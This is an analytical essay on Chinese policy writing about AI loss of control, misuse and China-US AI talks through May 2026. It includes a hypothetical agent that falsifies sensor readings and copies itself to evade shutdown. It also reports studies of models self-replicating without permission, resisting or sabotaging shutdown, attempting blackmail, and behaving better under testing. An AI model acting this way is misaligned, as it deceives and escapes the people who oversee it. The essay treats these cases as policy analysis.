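Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)*, dated 28 December 2025 and posted on the CISS website three weeks later, tries to define loss of control. The entry is by Li Qiang, who directs the Military Law Institute at the China University of Political Science and Law. He found no established definition of the term for AI in Chinese writing, so he started from the ordinary meaning of control. He reasoned that controlling something means keeping it within bounds, which requires people to assess it accurately and correct it as it goes along, and that they have lost control when they can no longer do so.

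The definition has two conditions. The first is that the system no longer works towards the goals people intended, and the second is that people can no longer supervise it effectively or intervene. The glossary joins them with "or", so meeting either is enough.

Suppose a company assigns an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, to keep a vaccine warehouse cold at the lowest cost.

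- The agent finds that it can save electricity by switching off the cooling at night and feeding false readings to the thermometers. A guard notices and shuts it down. The system has departed from what the company wanted, but people could still stop it.
- The agent does exactly what the company wants, but makes thousands of small adjustments an hour, and nobody on the staff can follow them or run the cooling by hand any more. Nothing has gone wrong yet, but people have lost the ability to step in if it does.
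- The agent falsifies the readings and, when the guard shuts it down, goes on running from a copy it has made on another server. Control has failed in both dimensions.

The second case is easy to overlook because there is no accident to report. It may also be the most common, since companies buy agents so that their staff do not have to watch every step.

The glossary has a separate term, "behavioral loss of control", for harm like that in the first case. It means that an agent leaves its intended course, with unpredictable physical consequences, because its objective does not match what people want, it manages its resources badly or its behaviour drifts as it evolves. The warehouse agent's objective was badly matched, because its instructions rewarded low cost but did not state that the vaccines had to be kept safe. None of these failures requires an AI with a will of its own. The glossary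 also includes a more dramatic scenario from the 2025 version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, in which AI suddenly becomes much more intelligent, develops self-awareness and competes with humanity for control.

The entry stretches the term "loss of control" too far when it applies it to knowledge of nuclear, biological, chemical and missile weapons, meaning that terrorists could use a model to learn how to build them. In that case, the model may be doing what its user asks, and the authorities that guard the knowledge have lost control. Governments need to prevent both kinds of loss of control, but improving a model's behavior does not stop a hostile user who can remove its safeguards.

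The entry's most original suggestion draws on two tests in international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it pays, trains or equips the group and also helps to organise or plan its military actions. "Effective control" is stricter and requires proof that the state ordered the particular act. Li Qiang proposes that both tests could apply to AI systems by analogy. The warehouse company had overall control of its agent because it set up the whole operation, but it did not have effective control over the false readings because it never ordered them. The choice of test matters much more when the operator is an army.

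### How the two dangers are connected

Loss of control could itself cause a strategic misjudgment. CISS has warned of this possibility, and it is the strongest reason for treating Li Yan's two risks as one problem. In a hypothetical case, a military agent built to map a rival's networks in peacetime breaks into a missile command system without orders. Its government can truthfully deny ordering the intrusion, but the rival sees only an attack by a system that the government built and deployed, and has no quick way to check the denial.

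Military AI could also cause misjudgment while doing what its operators ask, so better control would remove only some of the causes. A commentary on China-US Focus says that military AI leaves commanders less time to decide, and that people may draw the wrong conclusion from its advice because its reasoning is opaque and its data may be unreliable. It adds that either side could use AI to flood the other with false video and news at a time when both are already suspicious.

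It is harder to establish whether rivalry makes loss of control more likely. The usual argument is that a country afraid of falling behind will test its systems less thoroughly, as Chris Meserole feared when he helped set up the CISS-Brookings talks. That fear is reasonable, but companies within one country also race each other, and would do so even if China and the United States were allies. Rivalry also gives governments a reason for caution, because armies don't want weapons they can't control.

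Open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, provide a more specific connection. In December 2025, *America's Genesis Mission* (Li 2025) credited open models such as DeepSeek and Qwen with putting China at the forefront of AI despite its limited access to advanced chips. These models help China compete, but a developer cannot withdraw every copy of a model it has published, and CAICT's January report concedes that simple safeguards on the provider's side are hard to apply to open models. If someone later discovered a dangerous behaviour in one of them, people would have lost some of their ability to intervene, which is the second of the glossary's dimensions. The same problem applies to open models published by American companies.

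According to the newsletter's summary, Li Yan traces both dangers to uncertainty and does not claim that either causes the other. Developers do not know what a self-learning system will do, and governments do not know what a rival's technology can do or how the rival intends to use it. This modest claim is probably correct, but the two dangers need different remedies. Developers can learn more about their own system by testing it, but testing will not reassure a rival that never sees the results. A direct line between governments can help contain an accident, but it does not make any system easier to control. Li mentions crisis management only in connection with misjudgment, and the summary reports nothing as specific about how to keep AI systems under control.

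### Why CAICT ranked loss of control medium-low

On 24 November 2025, shortly after Li's interview, CAICT published a 58-page report on AI safety that discussed loss of control in much calmer terms. According to AI Safety in China, the report proposed that regulators prioritize risks by their potential harm, their likelihood and the maturity of the underlying technology.

| Priority | CAICT's assessment | Example |
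|---|---|---|
| High | Serious and likely, already present in current systems | None given |
| Medium | Relatively low severity, high likelihood, mature technology | Data leaks by chatbots in certain industries |
| Medium-low | Very high severity, low likelihood in the near term, immature technology | Self-awareness and loss of control in AGI |
| Low | Still at the trial stage, no threat yet to the physical world, or limited reach online | AI applications in emerging fields |

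CAICT thus ranked data leaks from chatbots above loss of control. It did not deny that loss of control could be catastrophic, but it thought AGI was too far off for the danger to be urgent, and it called for long-term monitoring and technical preparation. Other prominent Chinese experts also thought AGI was far off. Zhang Yaqin of Tsinghua University said in a December 2025 lecture that truly autonomous AGI would take 15 to 20 years.

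The ranking makes sense for an organisation that tests products for industry, because companies can fix a data leak this year but nobody can test safeguards on a system that does not exist. However, likelihood and maturity overlap. An immature technology is unlikely to do harm soon, so the method lowers the priority of loss of control twice for the same reason. The method also does not settle how much weight to give extreme severity. Suppose, for illustration, that a leak has a 90 percent chance of happening in a given year and does one unit of damage, while a catastrophic loss of control has a 0.1 percent chance and does 100,000 units. The expected damage is 0.9 units from the leak and 100 from the loss of control. Nobody knows the true figures, and different guesses would give a different order, but putting the leak first means assuming that the catastrophe is either extremely unlikely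 or less severe than in this example.

The case for preparing early is also stronger when a mistake cannot be undone. Zhou Hui, a legal scholar at CASS, argued around the same time that the law should let the State Council suspend the development or deployment of particular high-risk AI technologies, under strict conditions to prevent abuse. He cited scientists' warnings that misaligned superintelligence could threaten human survival, and rejected the idea that China could develop AI first and regulate it later.

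Some evidence from 2025 suggests that parts of the problem were less remote than the phrase "AGI-related" implies. Researchers at the Shanghai AI Lab tested whether agents would copy themselves without permission when their workload suddenly surged or when someone reduced their resources. More than half of the 21 models tested showed a tendency to do so.

CAICT's January report adds foreign examples. Palisade Research, an American group, found that OpenAI's o3 model resisted shutdown in 7 of 100 tests, and that several models sometimes sabotaged the shutdown script even after being explicitly told to allow it. In another experiment, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail the people about to shut it down in up to 84 percent of runs. Other researchers found that models with strong reasoning and memory behaved more safely during tests than in normal use. If this is common, good test results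 are weaker evidence of safety than they appear.

The experimenters set up these situations to provoke the behaviour, so the percentages do not estimate how often it happens in ordinary use. They do show that a model can resist its operators without being an AGI or self-aware. CAICT's November report had tied loss of control to self-awareness, citing as evidence of self-awareness a case in which AI agents conversed in a non-human language. That is weak evidence, because computers constantly exchange data in codes that people cannot read. The January report separates loss of control from self-awareness more carefully. It lists resistance to shutdown among the current challenges for industry, and notes there that research on superintelligence is moving from theory into early practice. It discusses self-awareness only in its closing remarks on the distant future.

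CAICT had meanwhile mostly tested for more immediate dangers. With the November report, it published tests of 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.AI, rating one model's risk as controllable, three as low, nine as medium and two as high. People without expertise obtained working attack code in 32.7 percent of attempts, and 9.5 percent of the outputs could do real harm without any changes. When testers used more advanced methods to bypass the safeguards, the models refused less than 40 percent of the time. CAICT could measure this risk in products already in use, which helps to explain the ranking.

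In February 2026 CAICT released version 2.0 of its AI Safety Benchmark, the set of tests it had launched in 2024. AI Safety in China describes what it added to the existing tests of content, resistance to attack and applications:

- frontier safety, which covers self-awareness, deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields
- safety in particular settings, such as energy, finance and transport
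- the safety of agents and the platforms they run on.

Adding loss of control to the tests is consistent with CAICT's ranking, since the November report had recommended this kind of monitoring and preparation for a distant risk. The first results covered agents that run on users' own devices. These agents seldom produced harmful content, but many struggled to refuse unsafe or malicious tasks. The tests CAICT announced for the first half of 2026 covered only some of the new categories, and it gave no date for a full set of results on the frontier risks. Until it publishes those results, the benchmark shows what CAICT considers worth testing but not how Chinese models perform on loss of control.

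### Whether nuclear weapons are a good model

Much of the writing on misjudgment draws analogies with nuclear weapons. CICIR reasoned from mutual assured destruction in its 2024 forecast, and Xiao Qian of CISS had taken encouragement from the nuclear powers' joint glossary. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai of Shanghai Jiao Tong University argue in *跨越核技术类比陷阱* (2025) that the comparison misleads in two ways. In what they call the "disruptive technology" error, people notice that AI and nuclear technology are both disruptive but ignore differences in their nature and effects on the world. In the "Cold War" error, people treat China and the United States as a new version of the Soviet-American contest and forget that other countries and organisations matter.

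Li Yan rejected the comparison for her own reasons. Her December article responded to the Genesis Mission, an American programme to combine scientific data, the national laboratories' computing power and automated experiments, which US officials had likened to the Manhattan Project. Li wrote that the bomb was a single breakthrough, achieved in secret by concentrating resources on specific physical and engineering problems. She argued that AI advances through continuous improvements in data, algorithms and computing power, and that its value comes from use throughout society. She added that talent and technology move freely, so no country can monopolise AI.

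Li called the competition a "protracted war" rather than a sprint. Chinese readers know the phrase from Mao, who used it in 1938 to argue that a weaker China would outlast Japan, so it expresses confidence as well as patience. Her view fits poorly with CICIR's January 2024 warning that self-improving AI could give the leader an advantage that latecomers would never make up. If a permanent lead is possible, both countries have reason to hurry and to fear each other's next model. A temporary lead is much less frightening, so each side has time to test its systems properly if Li is right that the contest will be long and no country can monopolise the technology.

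Li was writing in English about an American project, so she had an obvious motive to play down its importance. But an opinion piece in Chinese under her name, *在乌镇聆听科技行业青年精英的声音* (2025), makes a similar case for what it calls "technological long-termism". It says AI is still at an early stage and praises young Chinese entrepreneurs who do not treat it as a quick way to make money. This is some evidence that the call for patience is not aimed only at foreign readers. Neither article settles whether AI could improve itself fast enough to end the long contest early.

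Su and Jia's criticism is most useful for arms control. Inspectors could count missiles, but anyone can copy a model in minutes and use it either to write advertisements or to plan an attack. The Cold War error also matters in practice. Meserole had hoped that norms agreed by the two leading AI powers would spread to others, but open-weight models give other countries, companies and criminals capabilities of their own, so an agreement between Beijing and Washington would bind only some of those who could do harm.

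Despite this criticism, governments should keep some of what they learned from the Cold War. A direct line between leaders is useful whatever technology has caused the crisis. When AI is used to find missiles or advise on launching them, the risk involves nuclear weapons themselves rather than an analogy to them, so the old reasoning about first strikes applies directly.

### Why rivals cooperate on some risks and race on others

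Qi Haotian of Peking University observes in *超越二元论* (2025) that countries compete and cooperate over AI at the same time, so calling the whole relationship competitive or cooperative explains little. He sorts AI risks by level and by identifiability, meaning how easily people can recognise them. The level is high for military uses, critical infrastructure and sensitive data, where losses can be large and direct, and lower for commercial and social services. Identifiability is usually high for technical faults and low for complex interactions and indirect effects that take a long time to appear.

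By comparing risks on these two properties, Qi arrives at four types of relationship between countries:

- regulation and prevention (监管防控)
- joint development (协同发展)
- racing and confrontation (竞赛对抗)
- cautious isolation (谨慎隔离).

He tests the scheme on five cases: military modernisation, control of the risks from strategic nuclear weapons, green industry, the race to build large language models, and computing's energy use.

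The scheme helps to explain why the Chinese and American presidents could endorse human control of nuclear launches but not much else. Rivals race to modernise their militaries but show restraint over nuclear weapons. Both are high-risk, so the difference may come from how identifiable the risk is. People can easily picture a machine launching a nuclear missile by mistake, but it is much harder to say when a gradual build-up of AI in conventional forces becomes dangerous, and so harder to agree on where to stop.

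Loss of control is a difficult case for Qi's scheme because it includes risks of both kinds. Engineers can recognise a technical problem such as a faulty thermostat agent, but people may not notice the long-term, indirect risk of a society slowly handing over decisions until nobody can take them back. Tests such as CAICT's could make some of these risks easier to identify, which might make cooperation easier if both countries trusted the tests. Qi points out that when countries disagree about how high a risk is, they will differ in their willingness to cooperate and in the precautions they take, which adds friction. Such disagreement can also exist within one country, as Li Yan's warning and CAICT's medium-low ranking show.

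Qi's scheme has limited predictive power because the properties it relies on are not fixed. A language model can quickly go from being a commercial service to being a military tool. Whether a risk counts as high or identifiable depends on who is judging it and what they have already seen go wrong.

### Building military AI while negotiating limits

In *美国军备人工智能化对中美战略稳定的冲击*, Ding and Jiang (2025) make recommendations that seem to conflict. Ding Yi works at the Shanghai University of Political Science and Law and Jiang Tianjiao at Fudan University, and their article appeared in the journal of the Shanghai Institutes for International Studies. They argue that the United States is putting AI into its weapons to preserve its military advantage and hegemony, and is letting the technology spread from conventional to nuclear forces.

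Ding and Jiang expect this to damage strategic stability. They expect crisis stability to weaken because AI could make a country more inclined to launch a pre-emptive nuclear strike or could cause a crisis to escalate. They also expect the American programme to weaken arms-race stability, the absence of pressure to keep building more weapons, because it could set off a race in military AI, make the technology harder to control and leave each side knowing less about the other's forces. They recommend that China greatly improve its own ability to fight with AI so that it can defend itself if necessary, promote a global framework of rules for military AI, and look for areas where it can cooperate with the United States.

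There are reasonable arguments for doing both. A country has little bargaining power if it has little to give up, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement to limit strategic weapons in 1972, when the Soviets had roughly caught up. If China were confident that its nuclear forces would survive an attack, it would also have less reason to fire first, which would make both China and the United States safer. And states can agree not to let AI launch nuclear weapons while they continue to improve AI for logistics or air defence.

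But if American military AI can set off an arms race, as Ding and Jiang argue, Chinese military AI can too. Planners in Washington will see China's capabilities improving, just as planners in Beijing see America's, and neither can be sure that the other's purpose is defensive. Ding and Jiang complain that the American build-up makes weapons less transparent, but in January 2025 Jacquelyn Schneider was still waiting for China to publish military AI rules comparable to those of the United States. A Chinese build-up without such rules would give the Pentagon the same reason to complain.

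The two recommendations are compatible only if China is selective about which AI systems it builds and open about how it will use them. AI that protects Chinese communications or makes mobile launchers harder to find would help China's nuclear forces survive an attack without threatening America's. AI that tracks American submarines would threaten forces that the United States relies on for retaliation, and Washington would then have the same fear that CICIR described from China's perspective in 2024. Even defensive systems need limits, since an early-warning program that mistakes a satellite launch for an attack could start a war.

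Governments could agree on rules for nuclear command before either side builds much more, because such rules do not require equal forces. If China first tries to match the United States across all of military AI, it will have to decide when it has caught up, and counting models cannot establish parity the way counting missiles can. Both sides could then keep arming for years, each sincerely intending to negotiate once it felt secure enough.

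## Misuse, Mythos and the case for talks, January to May 2026

Early in 2026, the institutes turned to the use of AI by terrorists and criminals, a danger that China and the United States could discuss without first settling their military balance. According to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, Zhao Hai of CASS called at Davos in January for a revival of the official China-US AI dialogue, and Fu, the founding chair of CISS, urged cooperation on catastrophic AI risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. CISS also held talks in Munich with Brookings and with the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue, a Swiss mediation organisation. Misuse came up in both, and CISS published six essays on it in March.

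### How terrorists and criminals could use AI

In her March report with colleagues, Xiao Qian names four fields where AI could be misused: cyberattacks, disinformation, weapons of mass destruction, and autonomous or semi-autonomous systems. She points out that a criminal group can adapt a model that someone else has published or sold instead of developing its own. The model can help without inventing a weapon, because it can collect scattered public information, explain it in plain language and answer follow-up questions, which shortens learning that used to take years.

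Xiao's evidence includes tests by RAND researchers, who found that three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance relevant to making a dangerous virus. A novice would still need materials, equipment and practical skill. Xiao acknowledges such limits, noting that the latest International AI Safety Report, written by more than 100 experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, mostly describes possible routes to harm rather than actual attacks. The evidence is firmer for hacking, where several AI companies have found criminals using their tools in real attacks.

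Sun Chenghao, who covers terrorism in the same report, calls terrorists' use of language models scattered and experimental. After the attack on a Moscow concert hall in March 2024, supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated a video in which an AI-generated newsreader announced the group's claim of responsibility. Sun also describes Jaswant Singh Chail, who set out to kill Queen Elizabeth II in 2021 after weeks of conversation with a chatbot "girlfriend" whose replies fed his violent fantasies. Neither case required a frontier model, and Chail's conversations took place before ChatGPT existed, so they are weak evidence of what terrorists could do with the most capable systems.

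Lu explains that misuse is attractive because a group that attacks with an open model leaves other people to bear the damage, and has little reason to fear retaliation if nobody can trace the attack. He adds that such a group could stage a false-flag operation, an attack designed to look like someone else's work. This connects misuse with the fear of strategic misjudgment, because a government might blame its rival for an attack by a third party that wanted the two to fight. Both governments would then need a quick way to compare what they knew.

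Qi Haotian of Peking University warns against judging AI's danger by the model alone. AI that helps design biological agents becomes highly dangerous, he argues, when laboratories are poorly supervised, materials cross borders easily and practical know-how circulates online. This implies, though he does not say so, that governments can reduce the risk by tightening laboratory supervision or checking who orders dangerous materials, even if they cannot control every model.

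### Where the experts disagree

Xiao sees broad international agreement that disinformation and cyberattacks are near-term risks, that attacks with weapons of mass destruction are unlikely but could be extremely severe, and that people must keep meaningful control. She describes disagreement over whether to judge a risk by the intentions of the people involved or by its effects on the whole system. She links this disagreement to a move from "AI safety" to "AI security" in Western policy, including Britain's renaming of its AI Safety Institute as the AI Security Institute.

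In Chinese, Xiao calls the new approach *anquanhua* (安全化), the same word Li Yan of CICIR uses for building a state's capacity to protect itself. Xiao worries that governments will treat every AI question as one of national security and leave too little room for cooperation. A state could build the capacity Li wants and still heed Xiao's warning, but it would have to decide which AI problems really concern national security, as Xiao asks governments to do.

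American and Chinese experts also come to meetings with different concerns. *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?*, published in the newsletter Geopolitechs, is by a participant in track-two exchanges. He found the Chinese side mainly concerned with chip restrictions, model registration, content rules and copyright, while the Americans wanted to discuss catastrophic risks and agents that might deceive people or escape control. Some Chinese participants asked why a country without a federal AI law should lead the conversation on safety. The Americans replied that California has a law on frontier models and that existing consumer and cybersecurity rules apply to AI. These are one participant's impressions, but they help explain why CISS chose misuse as a subject. The dangers Xiao lists are much closer to the American concerns.

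### What CISS asks of governments

Li Qiang, who wrote the CISS glossary entry on loss of control, writes that China governs AI at home through laws on cybersecurity, data and biosecurity, along with more specific rules, rather than through a single AI law. Regulators, companies, industry bodies and the public share responsibility. By June 2025, China had 57 national and industry standards on AI safety. The following month, 18 companies disclosed how they were carrying out voluntary safety commitments. Li Qiang recommends testing models for risk, reporting incidents, sharing information about threats, checking users' identities and restricting the deployment of high-risk models.

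Many of Li Qiang's examples involve online platforms, such as Weibo screening out tutorials for illegal AI products or Douyin testing how well its models recognise false information. These measures help against fraud and fake videos, but do much less about a foreign terrorist who downloads a Chinese open-weight model and runs it on a private computer, where no platform checks the user's identity. Li also defines "non-state actors" to include companies and universities, then claims that non-state actors can hardly ever use advanced AI responsibly. Together, these statements imply that most organisations that develop AI can hardly ever use it responsibly.

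The papers differ on how far to restrict the technology itself, though they don't acknowledge the disagreement. Sun wants countries to put highly capable models and key equipment under multilateral export controls, and cloud companies to check who is training large models on their machines. CICIR had described American export rules as a way to keep China behind. Sun thinks they mainly serve competition but may also keep powerful models from unidentified users. One of his examples is the AI Diffusion Framework, which the Biden administration issued in January 2025 and the Trump administration abandoned that May.

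Qi would rather strengthen regulators and technical safeguards than broadly limit the spread of AI, because that could hold back poorer countries. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at CISS, compares AI with nuclear weapons. Governments kept bombs away from terrorists largely by guarding scarce materials, but AI models are easy to copy and private companies own much of the computing power. Zheng therefore wants "non-proliferation" to target the most dangerous uses. This makes sense for models that are already public. Sun's controls could still work at an earlier stage, when only a few companies have the computing power to train a new frontier model.

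Lu goes furthest, proposing a binding convention modelled on the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phased out chemicals harmful to the ozone layer. It would set minimum standards for security reviews of open models and help poorer countries pay for compliance. The comparison is encouraging in that only a few companies made most of the chemicals, and only a few make frontier models. But the chemical companies could switch to safer products, whereas an AI developer cannot easily build a model that is excellent at programming but useless for hacking.

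### What Mythos changed

In April 2026, Anthropic, an American AI company, showed how serious that problem was when it disclosed Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit software flaws by itself. Anthropic gave access only to selected users, citing the danger of misuse. Geopolitechs reported that most of the flaws the model had found were still unpatched or within the period when researchers keep details private so that developers can fix them.

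Mythos exposed a weakness in Xiao's advice from the previous month. She had suggested that developers could consider openly releasing programming tools and general reasoning abilities, while restricting models with a proven ability to help with weapons of mass destruction or advanced deception. Mythos was dangerous largely because it was so good at programming. Anthropic's decision did fit her recommendation that developers test a model before release, start with limited access and widen it in stages.

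Li Yan of CICIR sees the same decision as an attempt to preserve American dominance. In *AI's Mythos Moment Arrives*, Li (2026) objects that Anthropic gave access to the American and British governments and to partners such as Amazon, Apple and Google, a group she calls an "exclusive AI club". She argues that the decision makes technological independence more urgent for China, because a country shut out of advanced models, computing power and technical standards would face grave threats to its security. Her byline in June listed her as director of the president's office at CICIR, which suggests she is close to the institute's leadership.

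Li has a point about the effect of restricting Mythos. If the model finds a flaw in software that Chinese banks also use, the banks have to wait for someone else to fix it, while trusted American companies can look for such flaws themselves. But this does not prove Anthropic's motive. The company also kept the model from most American companies, and an open release would have given it to criminals as well as Chinese banks. Li mentions Anthropic's fear of misuse but does not consider how else it could have dealt with the danger. Her article also leaves out loss of control, a risk she had raised the previous autumn.

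Mythos probably did more to change minds in Washington than in Beijing, where Zhao, Fu and Zheng had called for talks or cooperation before Anthropic announced it. The Trump administration had shown little interest in reviving the safety dialogue until 24 April, when a Treasury official said that AI would be on the agenda for the coming summit. In the United States, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cited the security concerns around Mythos as a reason to start talks on reducing AI risks. Geopolitechs thinks American officials had also realised that restricting American models would achieve little if terrorists could soon get similar ones from China. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put Chinese developers six to twelve months behind Mythos.

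Chinese analysts saw Mythos as a concrete example of a risk they had mostly discussed in the abstract, which gave them a reason to talk to the Americans. They also saw it as an example of exclusion, and therefore a reason to distrust them.

### What Xi and Trump agreed

Trump visited China from 13 to 15 May 2026. On 19 May, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman confirmed that Trump and Xi had agreed to launch a government-to-government dialogue on AI. He said the two countries should work together on developing and governing AI, but did not say which risks the dialogue would cover, who would attend or when it would begin.

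The Americans were more specific but less formal. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, told CNBC that the two sides would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from getting hold of powerful models. He thought talks could start within four to eight weeks, though China did not confirm this. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, the White House had not formally announced the dialogue by then. Trump told Fox News that he wanted "some guardrails" but that it was hard to agree on them while the two countries were competing.

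The summit therefore restarted a process without settling what it would cover. Before the meeting, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the two governments were considering three subjects: AI models that behave unexpectedly, autonomous military systems, and attacks by non-state actors using open-source tools. Bessent publicly confirmed only the third. China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested that both countries "check brakes before setting off", a phrase that could apply to almost any safety problem.

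### CICIR's essay of 13 May

On the day Trump's visit began, CICIR published *The Great Changes in the World* (2026), an essay by a research group at its Institute of American Studies. The essay covers the whole relationship between China and the United States, and AI is only one part of it. It begins with the collapse of what the group calls the "liberal international order". The group notes that the last two major changes of order came after the world wars, and it wants the two countries to get through the present one without fighting.

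The group says relations have entered a "strategic stalemate" (战略相持). Like Li Yan's "protracted war", the term recalls Mao, who used it for the stage of a war when the stronger side can no longer advance and the weaker one is not yet ready to counter-attack. It suggests that China has withstood American pressure. Other Chinese strategists use the term too. *特朗普 2.0时期的中美战略相持与中国的战略运筹* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) predicts a long stalemate that could lead either to steadier relations or to confrontation, depending largely on what the two countries choose.

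CICIR recommends "constructive strategic stability" (建设性战略稳定). In arms control, strategic stability has a fairly precise meaning: neither side has much reason to strike first or enter an arms race. Analysts can test for it by asking, for example, whether a new missile gives one side a reason to strike first. The CICIR group uses the longer phrase to mean a relationship of mutual respect, peaceful coexistence and mutually beneficial cooperation, which both governments can easily endorse but which is hard to test because analysts have no comparable way to measure respect.

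The essay includes AI among the areas where the two countries need this kind of stability. As *China-US launch AI dialogue* summarises the passage, the argument has four steps:

1. AI, quantum computing, blockchain and biotechnology bring new opportunities for development and new kinds of risk.
2. General-purpose AI is improving quickly, so managing its risks has become a global issue. CICIR cites the International AI Safety Report for this and gives Mythos as an example.
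3. Loss of control over AI could cause security problems in five domains: nuclear, biological, information, financial and social.
4. Only China and the United States have the capacity, resources and convening power to lead other countries towards an effective system of governance.

The third step was new for CICIR as an institution, since Li Yan had given her 2025 warning about loss of control in an interview. In May 2026 CICIR's specialists on the United States issued the warning under the institute's name, so the concern had evidently spread beyond its technology experts.

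Mythos supports the second step better than the third. It shows how quickly AI is improving, but Anthropic withheld the model because people might misuse it, not because the company had lost control of it. Mythos is still relevant to loss of control, because a model that can break into computer systems might be able to spread beyond the machines its operators control. That would make it much harder to stop if it no longer followed instructions.

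The new dialogue might have to cover all five domains. Generals would have to deal with faulty warning systems that could mislead a nuclear commander, and central bankers with automated trading that could spread a financial panic within minutes. Neither group would know much about biological laboratories. One delegation of diplomats could agree on general principles for all five domains, but practical measures would require separate groups of specialists.

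The final step fits poorly with China's diplomatic positions. China's Global AI Governance Initiative gives the United Nations the central role and calls for rules based on broad consensus, and Beijing likes to speak for developing countries. Some Chinese analysts fear that a bilateral arrangement would look like a "G2", in which two powers decide for everyone else. Li Yan's article three weeks later presented China as a promoter of multilateral governance and did not propose joint leadership with the United States.

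The positions are compatible if China and the United States use their influence to bring others to an agreement that the United Nations then negotiates. In the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), researchers at Fudan similarly propose that the two governments handle crises, military AI and misuse directly, and leave broader rules and the sharing of benefits to multilateral bodies.

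CICIR's "only" is still too strong. Britain convened the first AI safety summit, the European Union passed the AI Act, and a Canadian scientist led the report that CICIR cites. But such efforts will not control the risks of frontier models if China and the United States refuse to take part, since their companies build most of the leading systems. In March, Zheng more accurately called cooperation between the two countries necessary but far from sufficient.

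### Three more limited approaches

Xiao, Sun and Cai Cuihong also published proposals for the two governments during the week of the summit, and these were more concrete than CICIR's.

| Author | Risks named | Measures proposed | Limits set |
|---|---|---|---|
| CICIR | Loss of control affecting five domains | Chinese and American leadership on global governance | None in the newsletter's summary |
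| Xiao | AI-enabled cyberattacks, biological misuse, malfunctions that look like attacks | Exchanges on safety testing, scenario exercises, shared terminology, communication about incidents | Narrow issues where interests overlap |
| Sun | AI in nuclear command, loss of control, terrorist misuse, deepfakes | Wider and more detailed nuclear commitments, shared risk assessments | No complete ban on AI in nuclear command, no "G2" |
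| Cai | Cyberattacks, fraud, loss of control, threats to infrastructure | Incident reports, exchanges on testing, crisis communication, early warning | Reciprocity, high-risk issues only, a role for the Global South |

Xiao (2026), in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, argues that treating AI only as a rivalry would waste one of the few remaining chances to cooperate. She considers a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and proposes more modest measures. These would suit a relationship with little trust, since two laboratories can compare how they test for a dangerous ability without sharing their models. They would also give engineers on both sides work to do between summits. But exchanging testing methods would not oblige anyone to act on a bad result.

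Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, starts from the 2024 statement that people must control decisions to use nuclear weapons. He would extend it horizontally by asking Britain, France and Russia to accept the principle and by taking it to the United Nations. He would also consider applying it to other strategic weapons. He would extend it vertically by breaking nuclear operations into steps and assessing the risk at each. For instance, China and the United States might let AI sort satellite images but require people to confirm an attack warning by some other means.

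The vertical extension is more useful because it would make negotiators decide what human control means in practice. It would also be harder, because officers would have to discuss how they use AI in some of their most secret systems. Sun accepts that neither side will be very transparent soon and suggests that former officers and scholars start the work in track-two talks.

Cai is the most concerned with protecting China's freedom of action. She supports exchanges on incidents and testing only if they are reciprocal, and says that China will not accept frameworks that Washington alone has defined. She also wants talks to leave alone ordinary civilian AI, open-source models, scientific exchange and the movement of researchers. If open models were off limits, though, negotiators could not discuss one of the main routes to misuse that CISS had described in March.

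Cai's approach follows from her view of the wider relationship. In a journal article, she describes the relationship as "symbiotic competition" (共生性竞争), in which linked industries, common dangers and contacts between researchers limit rivalry but do not end it.

None of the four would limit how capable a model either country may build. Their proposals could reduce the harm from AI, or from misunderstandings about it, while both countries keep developing more powerful systems.

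### The June report on general AI and military use

In June, CISS published the essays by Xiao and Sun together with work by three other experts. Lu compares the two countries' routes towards AGI. He says the United States follows a "model-centric" path, relying on a few large companies to keep making models more capable. China follows a "general-purpose infrastructure" path, trying to spread AI through industry and public services by building computing networks and opening up places to use it. He thinks the American path may bring faster breakthroughs but could lock the country into a single technical approach. He considers the Chinese path more stable and controllable, but hard to coordinate and less predictable in the timing of its breakthroughs.

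Lu's claim that the Chinese path is more controllable deserves some doubt. Spreading AI widely avoids relying on one enormous model, but it also makes more factories, hospitals and local governments depend on systems their staff may not understand. The CISS glossary counts the loss of effective supervision as loss of control. By that definition, China's path may reduce the risk of a sudden breakthrough escaping control while increasing the risk that control is lost gradually.

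Qi's essay is about the armed forces. At the tactical level, he expects AI to speed up intelligence work and targeting, and he thinks failures would have fairly limited effects. Across a whole theatre of war, faster decisions and joint strikes could make an isolated incident spread before commanders can contain it. At the strategic level, he shares CICIR's fear of a disarming strike. He also expects AI to enter nuclear command at many points, so the danger is not limited to a machine launching the weapons. He is more even-handed than many Chinese writers, saying that both countries hope to use AI to shift the balance in their own favour.

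His most practical proposal is a communication channel that officials would use to establish whether an AI-related anomaly is real, whether someone has faked it and whether it is spreading, but not to settle who was to blame. Each side would quickly send a few basic facts, including when the incident happened, which sector it affected, how confident investigators were about its source and what they had done to contain it.

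If an AI agent disrupted an American port during a crisis over Taiwan, Washington could ask whether China had seen the same agent elsewhere, and Beijing could share evidence of a criminal group without admitting anything about its own forces. Washington might not believe the answer, but it would have something to check before retaliating. The channel would work only if someone were willing to reply. China's defence ministry declined a call from the American defence secretary in February 2023, just after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon.

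Dong Ting applies similar reasoning to disinformation and proposes that the two governments allow a few hours for consultation before responding politically to a suspicious video. Dong also wants technical labels on AI-generated images to remain readable when the images are shared between the two countries. A third idea, that governments publish more authoritative material for language models to draw on, is riskier. It could improve the models' answers about Taiwan or trade, but governments could also use it to spread propaganda through the models.

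### Whether the two sides would negotiate in good faith

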